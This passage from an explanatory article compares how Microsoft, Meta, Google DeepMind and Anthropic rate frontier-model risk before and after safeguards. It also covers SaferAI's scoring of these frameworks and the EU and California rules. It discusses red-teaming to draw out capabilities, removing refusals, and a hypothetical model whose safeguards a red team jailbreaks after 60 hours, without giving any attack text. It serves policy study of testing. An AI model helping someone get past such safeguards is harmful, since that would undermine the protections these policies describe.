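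Microsoft first runs general benchmarks, such as tests of scientific reasoning and software engineering, and looks more closely only at models that show frontier abilities. Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do. They may fine-tune it for the dangerous task, connect it to tools or have several copies work together, with resources scaled to those of likely attackers. Microsoft doesn't explicitly tell testers to remove the model's refusals.

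In setting the pre-mitigation score, Microsoft's assessors may consider "the impact of potential system-level mitigations" and how much the model adds to tools that people already have, as well as what the unprotected model can do. A model could therefore score medium before mitigation partly because Microsoft expects to put filters around it. Microsoft also uses this score to decide how much security the model needs, and counting filters would be a mistake there because they don't protect stolen weights.

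On Microsoft's biology scale, a model rates low if it "does not respond" to questions about weapons or if it offers only public information. A model that refuses only direct questions could therefore rate low, since Microsoft doesn't specify how hard testers should attack the safeguards in the second round. Even with a low or medium rating, a model can be released only if Microsoft's executives also accept that its benefits outweigh any residual risk.

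Meta's current policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, uses three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, and critical. Meta published it on April 8, 2026, as the second version of what it previously called the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). A model is rated high if its release could "substantially contribute" to one of Meta's threat scenarios, which are specific routes to a catastrophe. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skills becomes able to carry out complex biological work.

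Meta typically tests a version of the model without safety mitigations, and two executives assign a risk level based on the results. The company may release a model rated high only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". To check this, Meta usually works through the threat scenarios again, using test results, evidence about the safeguards and reports of incidents with other models. It can therefore count account bans and access limits, which OpenAI would have missed under its plan to repeat the same tests. Meta must still state a risk level after this review, which OpenAI stopped doing in 2025.

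The critical level is less clearly a pre-mitigation rating. Meta describes all three levels as measures of risk before mitigation, but a model can count as critical partly because its risk "cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context". The same model might therefore drop to high if Meta planned a more restricted release. Oddly, Meta promises protections against theft without qualification for high models, but for critical ones only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta will continue developing a critical model only if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower, which is stricter than OpenAI's 2023 rule, which required only a reduction to High.

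Meta applied the new framework to its Muse Spark model, testing it before and after adding safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the residual risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's assistant. That finding wouldn't automatically apply to a release of the model's weights, and Meta promises to update such a report if it moves a model from closed to open release.

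### Google DeepMind: acceptable residual risk

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses standard risk-management terms. An "inherent risk assessment" compares a model's abilities with defined capability levels. If the model has reached one, a "residual risk assessment" follows. A model at a Critical Capability Level may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it has no mitigations. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for lesser but still significant harm.

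Google DeepMind defines its critical levels by what a model could do without mitigations, but doesn't require testers to use a version that never refuses. It runs "early warning evaluations" with tools, extra computing power and other aids that people are likely to add to the model. It sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, so that it should notice a model approaching one before the next full assessment. Critics wanted OpenAI to adopt this kind of safety buffer in 2023.

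Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches no tracked or critical capability level. If a model reaches either level for misuse, the company may release it only after an internal governance body finds the residual risk acceptable. If the level is critical, that body must also have a safety case. Internal use and further development don't require this review, but a model that could greatly speed up AI research needs a similar one before any high-risk internal use.

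Google DeepMind says its reviewers may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access and how often anyone has attempted similar misuse, but it doesn't say how much risk is too much. Ziosi and colleagues write that in ordinary risk management, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyzes the risk. Google DeepMind leaves much of that work until the model is ready for release. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement overall but criticizes the policy for still relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

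Google DeepMind's reviewers may also consider other companies' models. If a public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This resembles OpenAI's 2025 clause on rival releases, but Google DeepMind does not require itself to announce that it has relied on the argument. It defines its misuse levels by how much a model helps compared with a baseline of no generative AI, but allows reviewers to compare the residual risk with a baseline that includes existing rival models.

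### Anthropic: from required safeguards to Risk Reports

Anthropic's earlier policy was simpler to apply. From October 2024, it paired each capability threshold with required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). A model that reached the threshold for helping with known biological weapons needed the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic recorded its evidence in Capability Reports and Safeguard Reports, about six months before OpenAI adopted nearly the same names. Anthropic didn't assign a risk level after safeguards, because it only had to decide whether the safeguards met the standard. Safeguards for a model open to the public had to pass intensive red-teaming, while access controls and monitoring were enough for trusted users.

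Under that policy, Anthropic had committed to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but it dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic therefore now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

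Anthropic's recommendations for companies can differ greatly from its own plans. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends that companies make it unlikely for even well-resourced attackers to jailbreak a model reliably or misuse stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

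Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its public models and some internal ones. For each type of threat, the report analyzes "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations" and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, make that judgment. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it analyzes that model separately. The policy requires evidence about what each model can do but doesn't specify whether testers must first remove the model's safeguards.

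Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause to make its models safer, but it firmly commits to delay only in narrow circumstances involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can already make that case for their own models, it will wait until its protections match theirs.

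GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. It leaves open whether the change will do more good than harm, which depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies respond. The Risk Reports make one kind of evasion harder, because Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

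The four current policies compare as follows:

| Developer | Version tested | Level after safeguards? | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The model with its abilities drawn out, including by fine-tuning | Yes | A rating above medium, or residual risk that outweighs the benefits |
| Meta | Typically one without safety mitigations | Yes | Safeguards that fail to bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
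| Google DeepMind | The model with added tools and computing power | No | Residual risk that internal reviewers find unacceptable |
| Anthropic | Not specified | No | A decision by the CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer, with fixed grounds for delay only in narrow cases |

### One model under all four policies

Suppose a company has a model that can guide science graduates through making and spreading a known pathogen, but can't help experts invent a new one. The model refuses dangerous requests, classifiers screen its answers, and the company bans suspicious accounts. After 60 hours, a skilled red team still finds a jailbreak that gets useful answers to most of the team's weapons questions. Customers can reach the model only through the company's servers. A rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

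Under Microsoft's policy, the model should rate high before mitigation, because that level covers giving someone with a science education meaningful help with a known threat. Its rating after mitigation depends on whether testers use the jailbreak. If they only repeat their original questions, the model refuses and rates low. If they use the jailbreak, it gives the same help as before and still rates high, so Microsoft can't release it until the safeguards improve.

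Meta would probably also rate the model high, but would ask whether a small group of unskilled people could find such a jailbreak before the company banned them. If 60 hours of expert work is realistically beyond them, Meta could conclude that the remaining risk is moderate and release the model, but it would have to defend that rating in a public report. If the jailbreak later appeared online, the argument would no longer hold, because nobody would need the 60 hours to find it.

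If the model reached Google DeepMind's critical level for biological threats, the company could make the same argument in a safety case. It could add that the rival's model already gives attackers an easier option. Google DeepMind might therefore find it fairly easy to approve a release that Meta could barely justify.

The model would cross Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons, so the company would have to keep its protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer could still approve release despite the jailbreak if they thought the benefits justified the remaining risk. Under the earlier policy, the same jailbreak might have made the model fail the required red-teaming.

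Each developer's policy considers a rival's model at a different stage of the decision. Microsoft may consider it in the pre-mitigation score, so Microsoft could rate its own model medium from the start and never require the second evaluation. Google DeepMind may consider it only when judging residual risk. At Anthropic, if the comparison with a rival's model plays a major role in the decision, the Risk Report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. A rival's model should matter least at Meta, which chose which catastrophic outcomes to cover by asking what people can't do without general-purpose AI.

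The policies also differ if the company can't fix the jailbreak and decides that the remaining risk is too high for release. Microsoft would have to pause development as well as withhold the model. Google DeepMind could continue to use and improve the model internally, and Meta could continue developing it because its risk is high rather than critical. Anthropic's fixed commitments to delay wouldn't apply, since the danger doesn't come from the model's skill at AI research.

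Microsoft's rule therefore looks the strictest on paper, but it is strict in practice only if testers attack the safeguards seriously and assessors don't lower the first score because of the rival. Meta's approach seems the best designed of the four for this case because Meta considers how much effort an attacker needs but must still state a risk level that outsiders can dispute.

### How the frameworks scored

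SaferAI, the nonprofit that had assessed OpenAI's 2023 framework, compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each policy on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and who is responsible.

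Under one proposal, each company would state the most risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and then pair a measure of danger with a measure of control. In an invented example, if a model raises novices' success at a weapons task by more than 20 percentage points, its safeguards must withstand at least 200 hours of a red team's attempts to jailbreak it. The 20-point threshold serves as a pre-mitigation rating and the 200-hour threshold as a post-mitigation rating, but an outsider could check both. The company would also have to show that meeting the 200-hour threshold keeps the remaining risk below its stated limit.

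By this standard, no company did well:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | 34% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% |
| A company that adopted the best practice found on each criterion | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues take the 54% as evidence that companies could do much better using existing practices. The gap was largest in governance, where combining the best existing practices would score 75%, while the median score was 20%. For analyzing and evaluating risk, even the combined best practices scored only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. To check a decision about residual risk, an outsider would most need to know how much risk the company accepts.

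The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. One example was the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which dropped an earlier reference to continued testing after mitigation. That version, from September 2025, still included a section on evaluating mitigations. In version 3.1, the company made residual risk assessment a separate step. It says it "may" update these assessments based on evidence gathered after release, but doesn't commit to doing so.

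The scores measure whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Scoring involves subjective judgment, and the benchmark comes largely from a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The scores also predate all four policies described above. Anthropic ranked first with a policy in which it still promised adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did. The 2026 rewrite added regular Risk Reports and some outside review but removed that promise, so a new score could be higher or lower.

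### What the EU and California require

Two sets of rules give these company policies some legal force. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

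The Code addresses risk both before and after safeguards. Under it, companies should give evaluators adequate access to a model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. A company must also define and justify its own criteria for accepting systemic risk, and may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under those criteria. This makes it harder for a company to leave its standard unstated, but doesn't guarantee that the standard is strict.

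California's SB 53 gives companies more discretion. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic capabilities, apply mitigations, and review whether those mitigations are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law doesn't require a test without safeguards or set a limit on the remaining risk, so a company could comply by using either Microsoft's two ratings or Google DeepMind's single judgment.

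A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The wording of each policy therefore matters. If Microsoft released a model that its own testers had rated high after mitigation, the state could point to a specific broken rule. It would be much harder to show that Google DeepMind had released a model with "unacceptable" risk, because the company's own reviewers decide what is acceptable. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguer commitments.

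Microsoft revised its framework partly in response to the EU and California rules and matched its scope to them. Other companies keep their legal commitments in separate documents from their voluntary ones. Anthropic covers California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI also has a separate framework for the EU and California. A commitment that appears only in a voluntary policy may therefore be harder for California to enforce.
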